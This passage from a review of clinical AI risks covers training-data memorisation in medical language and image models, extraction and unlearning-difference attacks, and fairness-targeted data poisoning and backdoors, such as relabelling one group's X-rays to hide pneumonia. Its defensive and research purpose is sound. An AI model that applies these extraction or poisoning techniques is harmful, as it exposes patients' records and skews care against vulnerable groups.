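Part of the difference comes from the information the researchers gave the models. Lehman and colleagues supplied only a name and a title, and in 2026 a name with basic demographics still revealed almost nothing. The family doctors' notes also began with details of the visit, so the newer model had learned to continue from exactly the information the attacker supplied. MIMIC-III notes, by contrast, rarely tied a name to the text around it.

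Model size, repetition and fine-tuning also matter, though no study has changed them one at a time between the 2021 and 2026 experiments. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Meditron, a medical model trained on clinical guidelines. Given the first 50 tokens of a guideline, the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced a run of 30 tokens in 10% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 22%.

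They also fine-tuned Llama 3, a general language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. Its most likely diagnosis was correct 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. It also reproduced more of the records, especially when given a longer opening:

| Length of the real opening | Outputs with a 30-token match, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
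|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The original model had presumably not been trained on these private records, so its matches at 500 tokens probably came from stock phrases or from repeating the opening. Such matches account for about a quarter of those found after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may not be those of patients, since the example in the paper is a doctor's signature. In a second medical model, copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping at the seventh pass limited copying to 7.5% of outputs, compared with 11.6% after ten passes.

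The result was much less alarming for German hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. The team gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its most likely continuation was that name. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters got one right before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When also given the name's first letter, it got 25 right before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but these covered only 15 different names each time. Without the first letter, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters got 51 right before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards.

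Repetition only weakly predicted which names leaked, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team made the training steps about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. This could help explain the contrast with the family doctors' notes, where the task was to predict the next word of the note.

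Whether a model reproduces its training data also depends on how it is prompted. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction* (2026) tested fine-tuned clinical models with direct requests to repeat their training questions, and none returned a question word for word. However, the models did complete a question when given a long part of it. A hospital that tests its model only with direct requests could wrongly conclude that the model has memorised nothing.

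### Recalling a patient or predicting a disease

A model can correctly predict a patient's disease without having memorised the patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. If the record mentions a cough and weight loss, a good model should predict tuberculosis. The same prediction from a record that mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain suggests that the model has memorised that patient's data.

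Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests for models that generate patient records as codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Two tests check how closely the generated records match real ones and whether they reveal sensitive diagnoses. Two check for leakage in the model's internal representations, using membership inference among other methods, and the other two examine individual patients and small groups. The team ran the tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on hospital records without names.

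In the test for sensitive diagnoses, they removed codes directly related to the condition, had the model continue the record many times, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. Given only demographics, the model flagged nobody. With the first 50 codes of the record, the results were:

| Condition | AUC | Cases flagged | Flags correct | Patients with the condition found |
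|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.74 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0.75 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 0.72 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Many of these flags may be sound predictions. One patient flagged for HIV had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. A more worrying case was a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. The researchers counted this as a failure because the record gave no clear reason for the diagnosis. But drinking makes falls more likely, so the model may still have used a general pattern.

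To investigate these cases, the team changes personal details, such as the patient's age, and runs the model again. If 47- and 49-year-olds with the same history as a 48-year-old patient get similar predictions, the model is probably using a general pattern. If the prediction appears only for the 48-year-old, the model is probably reproducing one patient's record. In the two cases the team presents in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, patients of similar ages got similar predictions. Age is the only demographic information EHRMamba2 uses, which limits what this test can show. Comparing patients inside and outside the training data, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence of memorisation on average, but doesn't show whether a particular answer came from one patient's record.

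Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both studies, argues in *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* (MIT News) that an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests poses very little added risk, because they already have the patient's protected data. Her argument is a good reason not to worry much about results that require 50 codes from the record. It doesn't apply to the model trained on family doctors' notes, because an attacker needed only the details of a visit.

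### Canaries and the exposure score

A developer can measure memorisation by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in which patient profiles end with a secret identifier. Because the identifier is made up, the model can only have learned it from the planted record.

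Waiting for the model to produce the canary by chance would miss weaker memorisation. Carlini and colleagues therefore introduced the exposure score, which *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) uses to measure the risk in fine-tuned models. The developer has the model score every possible value of the secret and finds the rank $r$ of the true one among $N$ possibilities:

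$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2 r.$$

For a six-digit identifier, $N$ is 1,000,000:

| Rank of the true identifier | Exposure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.0 | No sign of memorisation |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | An attacker would need 1,000 guesses |
| 1 | 19.9 | The model's first guess is correct |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A single canary can rank highly by chance, so a developer should plant several and compare their ranks with those of identifiers left out of the training data.

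The score applies to the canaries, and real records may behave differently. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that leakage of planted text increases with its exposure in training. A canary that appears once could therefore understate the risk of leaking a patient history that doctors have copied into ten notes. A random number also lacks the surrounding detail that Szep and colleagues think affects memorisation. A more realistic test would plant complete records for invented patients, with histories repeated across visits.

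### Filters, suppression and deletion

Hospitals can also place a filter between the model and the user to remove names, record numbers and other identifiers, but such filters may miss sensitive information. Li and colleagues manually reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with real records and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detector had overlooked, 23 of them patients' genders. They also found 98 other sensitive details outside the standard definition of an identifier, including histories of substance abuse, family relationships and treatments.

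Removing names from the output would do little against the attack on the family doctors' notes, because the attacker already knows the patient's name and wants the diagnosis. A filter that blocks exact copies of training text would miss a diagnosis the model paraphrased, or one a reader could infer from a drug mentioned in the output. It would also block a lot of harmless template text.

Developers can instead try to make the model retain less. Szep and colleagues compared four methods and found that training the finished model to suppress names usually gave the most consistent balance between privacy and performance. On the discharge summaries, differentially private training reduced how often the model produced any name from the dataset by over 60%, more than any other method, but its results varied widely between runs.

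Training a model further for another purpose doesn't reliably remove what it has memorised. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on medical exam questions and compared it with the original. Of the guideline passages that at least one version reproduced, 62% to 87% were reproduced by both. A model that a hospital adapts from a supplier's may therefore still reproduce patient records from the supplier's training data.

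Deleting a patient's data from a model can create a new risk if an attacker has access to the version from before the deletion. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested this on artificial patient records, assuming the attacker knew details such as a name, birth date or visit date. The original model reproduced 14% of the deleted records in full, and the model after deletion reproduced none. An attack that compared the two models recovered 21%, because the differences between them helped reveal what the developer had removed.

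### Scans copied by diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to generate images from noise by removing noise added to real images during training. If they train for a long time on only a few scans, they may learn to reproduce those scans.

Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, found such copies in models trained on heart CT and knee MRI scans. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, then tested models trained on four datasets, generating as many images from each model as it had trained on. The table gives results for one widely used type of diffusion model.

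| Training data | Training scans | Training scans copied | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The researchers trained a network to summarise each image as a short list of numbers that stays similar when someone rotates, flips or slightly brightens the image, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss a copy that the model had rotated or flipped. They then found the closest synthetic image to each training scan. To set the similarity threshold for a likely copy, they measured how similar each training scan was to the nearest real scan in a separate set, and used the level that only 5% of training scans exceeded.

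This threshold produces some false alarms. When the team tested X-rays the model had never seen, the search flagged 5.9% of them as memorised, so perhaps a fifth of the X-ray figure could be due to chance resemblance. The search also becomes less reliable as the number of synthetic images grows, and it wrongly flagged 9.5% when the team used 20,000 synthetic X-rays instead of 10,000.

Two experts then examined 50 of the suspected X-ray copies. Each rejected six and judged most of the rest to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing blood vessels. One expert considered only 6 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the other only 13. For heart scans, their counts of exact copies by the same standard were 16 and 22 out of 25. Someone may still be able to recognise the patient from a copy with a missing vessel.

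Larger datasets lowered the share of scans copied but not the number. With the same number of passes through the data, a model trained on 5,000 X-rays copied about 2,700 of them, while one trained on 20,000 copied about 3,500. Rotating and flipping the X-rays during training cut the share copied from 32.6% to 5.6% but blurred some details. On heart scans, the same method reduced the share only from 40.5% to 36.0%.

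### Whether synthetic data solves the problem

Hospitals and researchers often propose sharing synthetic data instead of patients' records. The copied scans show that a synthetic image can still depict a real patient. Someone with another scan of that patient might be able to match the two, even without access to the training data.

A hospital can more safely release a fixed set of images than the model that made them, because it can compare every image with its training scans before publication. Someone with the model can keep generating images that nobody has checked. Choosing another kind of model may also help. In the X-ray tests, a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to make images and another to spot fakes, produced images of nearly the same quality with no confirmed copies.

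There is no standard rule for when a synthetic image is too similar to a training image. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* calls the current criteria subjective and reports that synthetic tumours resembled training examples more closely than synthetic healthy anatomy did. Removing every close match could therefore remove many of the rare cases that make the data useful. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, note that even without such filtering, generative models often fail to learn rare diseases and uncommon patient groups well.

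Synthetic tables and notes carry risks that a search for copied records can miss. In the warfarin study, synthetic records contained no real patients but still helped an attacker infer genotypes. Differentially private training can limit what synthetic data reveals about any one patient, however many records the model generates, but it usually reduces accuracy.

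## Bias amplified by accident and by attack (from 2020)

The attacks described so far extract patient information from a model. Bias amplification harms patients through the care they receive, and it often happens without an attacker. In 2020, researchers showed how to cause it deliberately, but others had already found unintended bias in software that American hospitals used every day.

### A risk score that predicted cost

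Many American health systems offer extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to score patients and choose who needs the help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital. The tool automatically put forward every patient who scored above the 97th percentile.

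The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The bias arose because the software predicted the cost of patients' care, while health systems wanted to find those with the greatest health needs. Black patients in the study had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients on average, yet their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the software predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

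### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for a similar problem in diagnosis. They trained classifiers on three public collections, totalling 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients, and counted how often each model wrongly reported "no finding" for someone with a disease. In the largest collection, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often even more common for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

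The same groups had fewer false alarms. The researchers argue that random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake, so the models were selectively classifying these patients as healthy. Newer models trained on both images and text still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed disease between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

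*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) argues that the 2021 study could not separate the models' bias from bias in the data. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and was especially unreliable for "no finding". If the labels are wrong more often for one group, they can make a model look biased when its predictions are correct, or hide bias when its predictions are wrong.

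A later, larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. No model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 models had a significant difference in false alarm rate, typically 12 more false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in one group than in another. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a typical difference of 6 per 100.

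Two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates if one group's scores are lower overall. Suppose the diseased patients in group A score 0.8 and 0.6 and the healthy ones 0.5 and 0.3, while the corresponding patients in group B each score 0.2 lower. The model separates diseased from healthy patients perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1.0. But with a shared threshold of 0.55, it detects both diseased patients in group A and only one of the two in group B.

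Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that separate thresholds are hard to set for small groups, and that racial categories are partly social and have unclear boundaries.

### Measuring amplification

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call their result a form of bias amplification, because doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups and the models add further errors. Checking such a claim requires a measure of the gap before and after training. The simplest one, which *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses for software that scores the work of English-language learners, is

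$$\text{BiasAmp}=\Delta_{\text{model}}-\Delta_{\text{data}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{data}}$ is the difference between two groups in the rate of positive training labels, and $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ is the same difference in the model's predictions. A positive result means the model widened the gap, and zero means the gap stayed the same.

A model can widen a gap between groups by being as accurate as possible. Suppose doctors refer patients to a specialist, and half the patients in each group have strong symptoms while half have mild ones. The model learns how often doctors referred each kind of patient, and recommends referral for the kinds they referred more than 50% of the time.

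| Symptoms | Group A: referred by doctors | Group A: referred by model | Group B: referred by doctors | Group B: referred by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Mild | 55% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| All patients | 67.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |

The doctors' gap was 5 percentage points and the model's is 50, so the amplification is 45 points. The model agrees with the doctors 67.5% of the time in both groups, so comparing accuracy between the groups would not reveal the amplification.

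A model with zero bias amplification can still be unfair. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that the measure includes only the bias that a model adds to what is already in the data. A model that predicted the cost of care perfectly would amplify nothing, but it would still direct help away from Black patients. Not every gap in the data is a bias, since some diseases are more common in one group.

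The first widely used measure of bias amplification, from 2017, did not properly account for base rates. According to the formula in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), it treated a condition as biased towards a group if that group made up more than an equal share of the people with it. Suppose 70% of a clinic's patients are women, and so are 60% of those with a certain disease. The measure would treat the disease as biased towards women, although male patients are more likely to have it. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) proposed a corrected measure and recommended reporting confidence intervals, because a model's fairness can vary from one training run to the next.

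*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) measures how biased labels affect models that outline breast tumours in MRI scans. The dataset had two outlines of every tumour, one by an expert and one by software that did worse on younger women. The researchers trained one model on each set of outlines and scored both against the experts' outlines, with 1 meaning perfect overlap.

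| Outlines used for training | Patients 40 and under | Patients 55 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Software's | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Training on the software's outlines widened the gap by 66%. Whether the second model also amplified the bias in the outlines it was trained on depends on the measure. The software produced good outlines for younger women 8.9 percentage points less often than for older women, and the second model widened that difference to 11.5 points. But it also produced more good outlines for both groups, and the younger women's rate rose from 70% to 79% of the older women's, which is closer to equal.

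*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a clinical language model's associations with those in its training notes. The model contradicted the notes in 65.6% of cases, and in 80% of cases about Black patients. The audit concludes that most of the bias came from the model rather than the notes. A contradiction shows that the model departed from its data, but not that it widened a gap already in the data.

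### Poisoning aimed at fairness

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) showed that an attacker could create or widen such gaps by adding examples to the training data. Earlier poisoning attacks were mostly designed to maximise a model's errors. This one searches for examples that shift decisions against one group and in favour of another with little effect on overall accuracy.

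They aimed to lower the disparate impact ratio,

$$D=\frac{\Pr(\text{favourable decision}\mid\text{disadvantaged group})}{\Pr(\text{favourable decision}\mid\text{advantaged group})}.$$

If a model offers follow-up care to 30% of one group and 50% of another, $D$ is 0.6. A rule of thumb from US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

The team tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida that researchers use to predict who will be arrested again. The white-box attacker knew the model and its training data. The black-box attacker had only similar data and used it to train a substitute model. Both attacks increased the disparity but affected accuracy less. On COMPAS, the black-box attack became erratic once the poisoned examples exceeded about 20%, and it sometimes reduced accuracy enough to reveal the attack. Poisoned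 examples designed for one kind of model also worked on several others, though less well on decision trees and random forests.

A clean model is the right comparison for these results, because ordinary training can widen the same gap. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a standard model on COMPAS with no attacker, and the ratio between racial groups fell from 48% in the data to 37% in the predictions.

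*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) introduced two more attacks and tested them on COMPAS, credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the target. The first adds false examples that resemble real people of the same gender but have the opposite outcome, which changes the model's decisions about similar people. The second calculates which examples would most strengthen the link between gender and outcome. The second attack had the largest effect on fairness, while the first usually reduced accuracy less. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy had little effect on fairness.

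These attacks used a lot of poisoned data, between 10% and 100% of the amount of clean data. For a hospital with 20,000 training records, even 10% would mean adding 2,000 false ones. The researchers used only examples that an anomaly filter would accept, but left open whether existing defences against poisoning would stop the attacks.

Later work has made the attacks more efficient and extended them to federated learning. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports larger effects on fairness than earlier methods across four kinds of model, with overall performance maintained. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on federated learning that increased disparity by up to 90%, and proposes a way for the server to limit each participant's influence on the shared model.

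### Changing the labels of one patient group

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, applied this kind of attack to medical images. They used 26,684 chest X-rays with labels for signs of pneumonia. In each experiment they chose one of 17 groups, defined by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". They altered the labels used to train and tune the model but left the test labels correct.

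Changing 75% of the women's pneumonia labels made the model miss significantly more women with pneumonia. Its overall performance did not change significantly, and neither did its AUC for women. The result was the same for patients under 20. A likely explanation is a threshold effect like the one Lotfinia and colleagues found. The false labels would lower the scores of the whole group, so the model would still rank sick patients above healthy ones within the group, but fewer sick patients would reach the shared threshold.

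Comparing groups with each other could also miss the attack. Before the attack, the model missed fewer cases among patients under 20 than among patients overall. With half the group's labels changed, its rate of missed cases was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and with 75% changed it was 5 points above. Neither difference was significant. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attacker could stop between these two levels, where the group looks average. Only a comparison with the group's own earlier results would show the harm in that case.

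The bias carried over to X-rays from two other hospitals, except for patients under 20, who were almost absent from those collections. It also spread to similar patients; for instance, targeting people aged 60 to 80 affected those aged 40 to 60. The experiments attacked only one group at a time and included too few patients over 80 to draw conclusions about them.

The paper calls the attack undetectable, but 75% of a group's positive labels is a large share to change. The number of labels depends on the group. Patients under 20 contributed about 1,070 of the 18,500 training images. If a fifth of those images showed pneumonia, the attacker would need to change about 160 labels, less than 1% of the training set. Under the same assumption, the attacker would need to change about 1,200 labels for women, or 6.5% of the set. Either change would be easy to find if someone reread the images.

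### The 250-image scenario

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, January 2026) describes a much smaller attack. An insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, or 0.025%. A hospital network then uses the model, which misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble known inequalities in care, so nobody investigates until a study of patient outcomes years later.

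This scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers did not test experimentally whether it could happen. They describe their eight scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents", and base the detection times on expert judgement.

The figure of 250 comes from research on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a small mark on an image or an unusual phrase. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are often enough, however large the training set. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests on everyday photographs and from language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Those tests counted an attack as successful if the model misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

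Models can often predict a patient's sex or race from an X-ray, so an attack could use a demographic group as its trigger. This trigger is much weaker than a mark on the image. Clean training images don't contain the attacker's mark, but a large dataset contains many correctly labelled cancers from the targeted group, and training on these counteracts the poisoned examples. This may explain NIST's report that larger groups take more poisoned examples to attack.

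Suppose the group in the scenario supplied 50,000 of the million images, and 1,000 of those 50,000 showed cancer. Changing 250 labels would affect 25% of the group's cancer images, far below the 75% at which Kulkarni and colleagues report a significant effect. Carefully designed images might do more damage than changed labels, but nobody has shown that 250 of them could produce this result in a clinical model.

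### Whether privacy law hinders detection

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find. Their main example is another hypothetical attack, in which 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented medical histories. Software records what they say, and the health system later trains its models on those records. To notice the pattern, it would have to compare visits across many patients. They argue that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, discourage such comparisons, and that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

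The November 2025 preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, made a stronger claim, suggesting that these laws might shield attackers. The published version acknowledges that both laws allow data processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, and describes the difficulties as operational rather than legally insurmountable. It interprets the laws but doesn't measure how much they delay detection.

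The argument applies best to investigations that span several hospitals. A hospital checking its own model's errors can usually use records it already holds. A more basic obstacle is that many datasets don't record patients' race, age or sex, which Kulkarni and colleagues say can prevent developers from noticing a problem that affects one group.

### Comparing errors between groups

The most direct check is to count a model's missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. The count has to use the threshold doctors will use, because AUC can stay the same while missed cases rise. Each group's results should also be compared with its results under the previous version of the model, in case an attack has lowered them from good to average.

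These comparisons are difficult because some differences between groups appear by chance. Dividing patients by four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three kinds of insurance gives 96 groups. If a hospital tests each one at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms even if the model is perfectly fair. Several scans from the same patient are also not independent evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues dealt with both problems by correcting for the number of models tested and resampling whole patients instead of single images.

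These tests miss bias against any group that the data doesn't identify, and they fail if the attacker also changed the test labels. They also can't show what caused a difference between groups, because poisoned labels and ordinary bias can both increase one group's missed cases without changing its AUC.

### Checking labels, images and records

A label audit can find the kind of change Kulkarni and colleagues made. Experts reread a random sample of each group's images without seeing the original labels. Suppose a fifth of a group's X-rays show pneumonia and an attacker has relabelled 75% of those as healthy. About 16% of the group's X-rays labelled healthy would then show pneumonia, so a radiologist who reread 50 of them would expect to find about eight cases.

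An audit is much less useful against a small attack. If 250 wrong labels were spread over a group's 50,000 images, rereading 1,000 images would turn up about five, too few to stand out from ordinary mistakes. Errors in the same direction within one group are suspicious, but labelling software or doctors who underdiagnose that group can produce the same pattern. The auditors' labels also have to be more accurate than the ones they are checking. When Parikh and colleagues tested a model against the software's flawed tumour outlines instead of the experts', the gap between age groups looked 40% larger than it was.

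Outlier checks automatically search the training data for examples that don't fit. They can catch crude poisoning, but a genuine X-ray with a false label looks like any other X-ray. For attacks on medical imaging, Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures, which look for statistical traces of poisoned examples inside a network. Kulkarni and colleagues report that this method and another based on clustering failed against a related label attack. A newer method, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. That attack used trigger images and did not aim to bias the model against a group of patients, so it is unclear how well SPECTRE would work against labels changed for one demographic group.

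These checks can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Records of patients with rare conditions look like outliers too, and Feldman's argument implies that removing them makes the model less accurate for similar patients. A hospital should therefore check which groups a filter removes most often before deleting any records.

Provenance records show who added or changed each training example, when, and from which system. They offer the best chance of distinguishing an attack from ordinary bias. If one account changed 160 pneumonia labels in a week, all for patients under 20, the hospital can question the account's owner. If the wrong labels came from every department over ten years, labelling software or clinical habits are more likely causes. The hospital can also use the records to find which examples to remove before retraining.

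Provenance does not show whether data is true. An insider who is allowed to add images leaves a normal-looking entry, and so does a doctor who records a fake patient's story. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospitals' own archives often don't track where their images came from. They also consider provenance records for models critical for defending against a compromised supplier.

### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

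A hospital can also train a second model of the same kind on a smaller set of carefully verified records and look for groups where the two models disagree. Parikh and colleagues' experiment worked similarly. The patients were the same and only the outlines differed, so the wider gap in the model trained on the software's outlines must have come from those outlines.

In practice, the comparison is rarely this clear. A small trusted dataset may contain few patients from the group in question, so the trusted model could be the one that is wrong. If both datasets share the same historical bias, the models will agree and the check will miss it. For example, two models that predict the cost of care would both rank Black patients too low, even if someone had carefully verified the billing records.

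Hospitals without trusted data could compare models from several vendors, or old and new versions of one model. Abtahi and colleagues propose doing this with MEDLEY, a system from *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025) that keeps the disagreements between models instead of averaging them away. A sudden rise in disagreement about one group would prompt a review. The researchers have not tested whether this detects poisoning, how many false alarms it would raise or what it would cost to run. Models from different vendors may share a poisoned dataset or pre-trained component, and would make the same mistakes if they did.

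Disagreement between two models can show that their data or training differs. Finding out whether someone caused the difference on purpose requires an audit or provenance records.

### How long monitoring takes

Monitoring after deployment can catch problems that earlier tests missed, but catching them in a small group may take years. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans a week, 5% of them from one group, and the disease is present in 2% of scans. The group then has 50 scans a week and, on average, one patient with the disease. The model has always missed 20% of these patients, and an attack or a faulty update raises this to 30%.

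To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the hospital needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}+0.842\sqrt{0.3\times0.7}}{0.3-0.2}\right)^2\approx 109$$

diseased patients from the group. At one a week, this takes roughly two years. The hospital would expect about 22 missed cases in that time at the old rate and 33 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 29. By then, the model would have missed about 11 people whom it would previously have found.

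The group accounts for one in 20 diseased patients, so the hospital's overall rate of missed cases rises from 20% to just 20.5%. Detecting that change from the overall figures alone, with the same certainty, would require about 40,000 diseased patients, or 38 years of data.

The two-year estimate is also optimistic. It assumes that the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If it had to estimate that rate from past patients, it would need about 231 diseased patients from before the change and another 231 from after. The hospital also has to find out which patients the model missed, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for months. If the hospital runs the test every week and acts on the first alarm, its false alarm rate will be well above 5%, unless it uses a method designed for repeated testing.

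A larger effect can be detected much sooner. If the model began to miss half of the group's cases, a hospital would need about 13 diseased patients to detect the change, which would take three months. Ten similar hospitals using the same model could detect the original increase in about 11 weeks by pooling their results, but legal caution about sharing data between institutions could delay this.

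Hospitals can avoid much of the wait by testing each new version of a model on past patients before using it. A hospital could run the same test in a day if it had scans from 109 people in the group who are known to have had the disease and whose records were not used in training. It would still need to monitor the model to catch changes that begin later, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

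*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* describes a feedback loop in models that keep learning from new records, where a model overdiagnoses a condition in one group and the false diagnoses become training data for the next version. Missed cases can have the opposite effect if the hospital records those patients as healthy. Monitoring that relies on the same records would count these mistakes as correct answers.

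### Whether the threat of attack is a distraction

Hospitals have good reason to worry about ordinary bias first. The cost-based risk score affected real patients across the United States, while the poisoning attacks described here were only experimental or hypothetical. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, sorted the causes of bias in its field into five categories, none of which was deliberate attack. The most common was unrepresentative data, at 38% of the instances it counted, followed by algorithm design at 21% and problems with labels at 19%. A hospital that spends its budget looking for attackers may neglect these causes. It may also blame outsiders for bias that comes from its own choice of what to predict.

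Most of the same tests work for both accidental and deliberate bias. Solans and colleagues say their method can also model the worst-case harm from honest labelling mistakes. Counting missed cases by group and rereading a sample of labels will help a hospital find a biased model whether or not anyone intended the bias.

Reducing ordinary bias also makes attacks harder to hide. In the 250-image scenario, nobody investigates the errors because they look like familiar inequalities. If the hospital investigated every such gap, the attacker could no longer hide the attack this way. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) shows that an attacker can also exploit a model's existing demographic bias after release, without access to its training data or parameters.

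Considering attackers adds precautions that a fairness review might leave out. People who can edit training labels should not be able to edit test labels, and the hospital should keep provenance records and earlier versions of the model. These precautions matter most once a test has found a problem, because attacks and accidental bias need different remedies. After an attack, the hospital has to block the attacker's access, remove the poisoned records and retrain the model. Those steps would not have fixed the risk score, which needed a different prediction target.

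## Checking models before they leave secure research environments (from 2021)

Researchers can work freely with patient records inside a secure research environment, but staff called output checkers must approve anything that leaves. Checkers have decades of experience with tables, charts and regression results, but far less with trained models. Around 2021, a group of British researchers began to work out how to check these models.

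### How checkers review tables

An output checker looks for results that could reveal something about an identifiable person. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues give the example of a table showing that one female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Someone who knew her could recognise her and learn how she died.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, describe three rules that checkers commonly use:

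- Each cell in a table must cover a minimum number of people, such as five.
- A regression must use at least ten more records than it has coefficients.
- A result should not reveal something about every member of a group. If a table shows that all the students in a survey had traces of cannabis in their blood, it reveals each student's test result.

Checkers apply these rules with judgement, because a zero in a table can be an important finding, for example that nobody with a certain gene had a disease. They spend little time on the coefficients of an ordinary regression, because each one summarises all the records and so almost never exposes one person. Frequency tables, percentiles and survival curves need a closer look.

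### Why a model defeats inspection by eye

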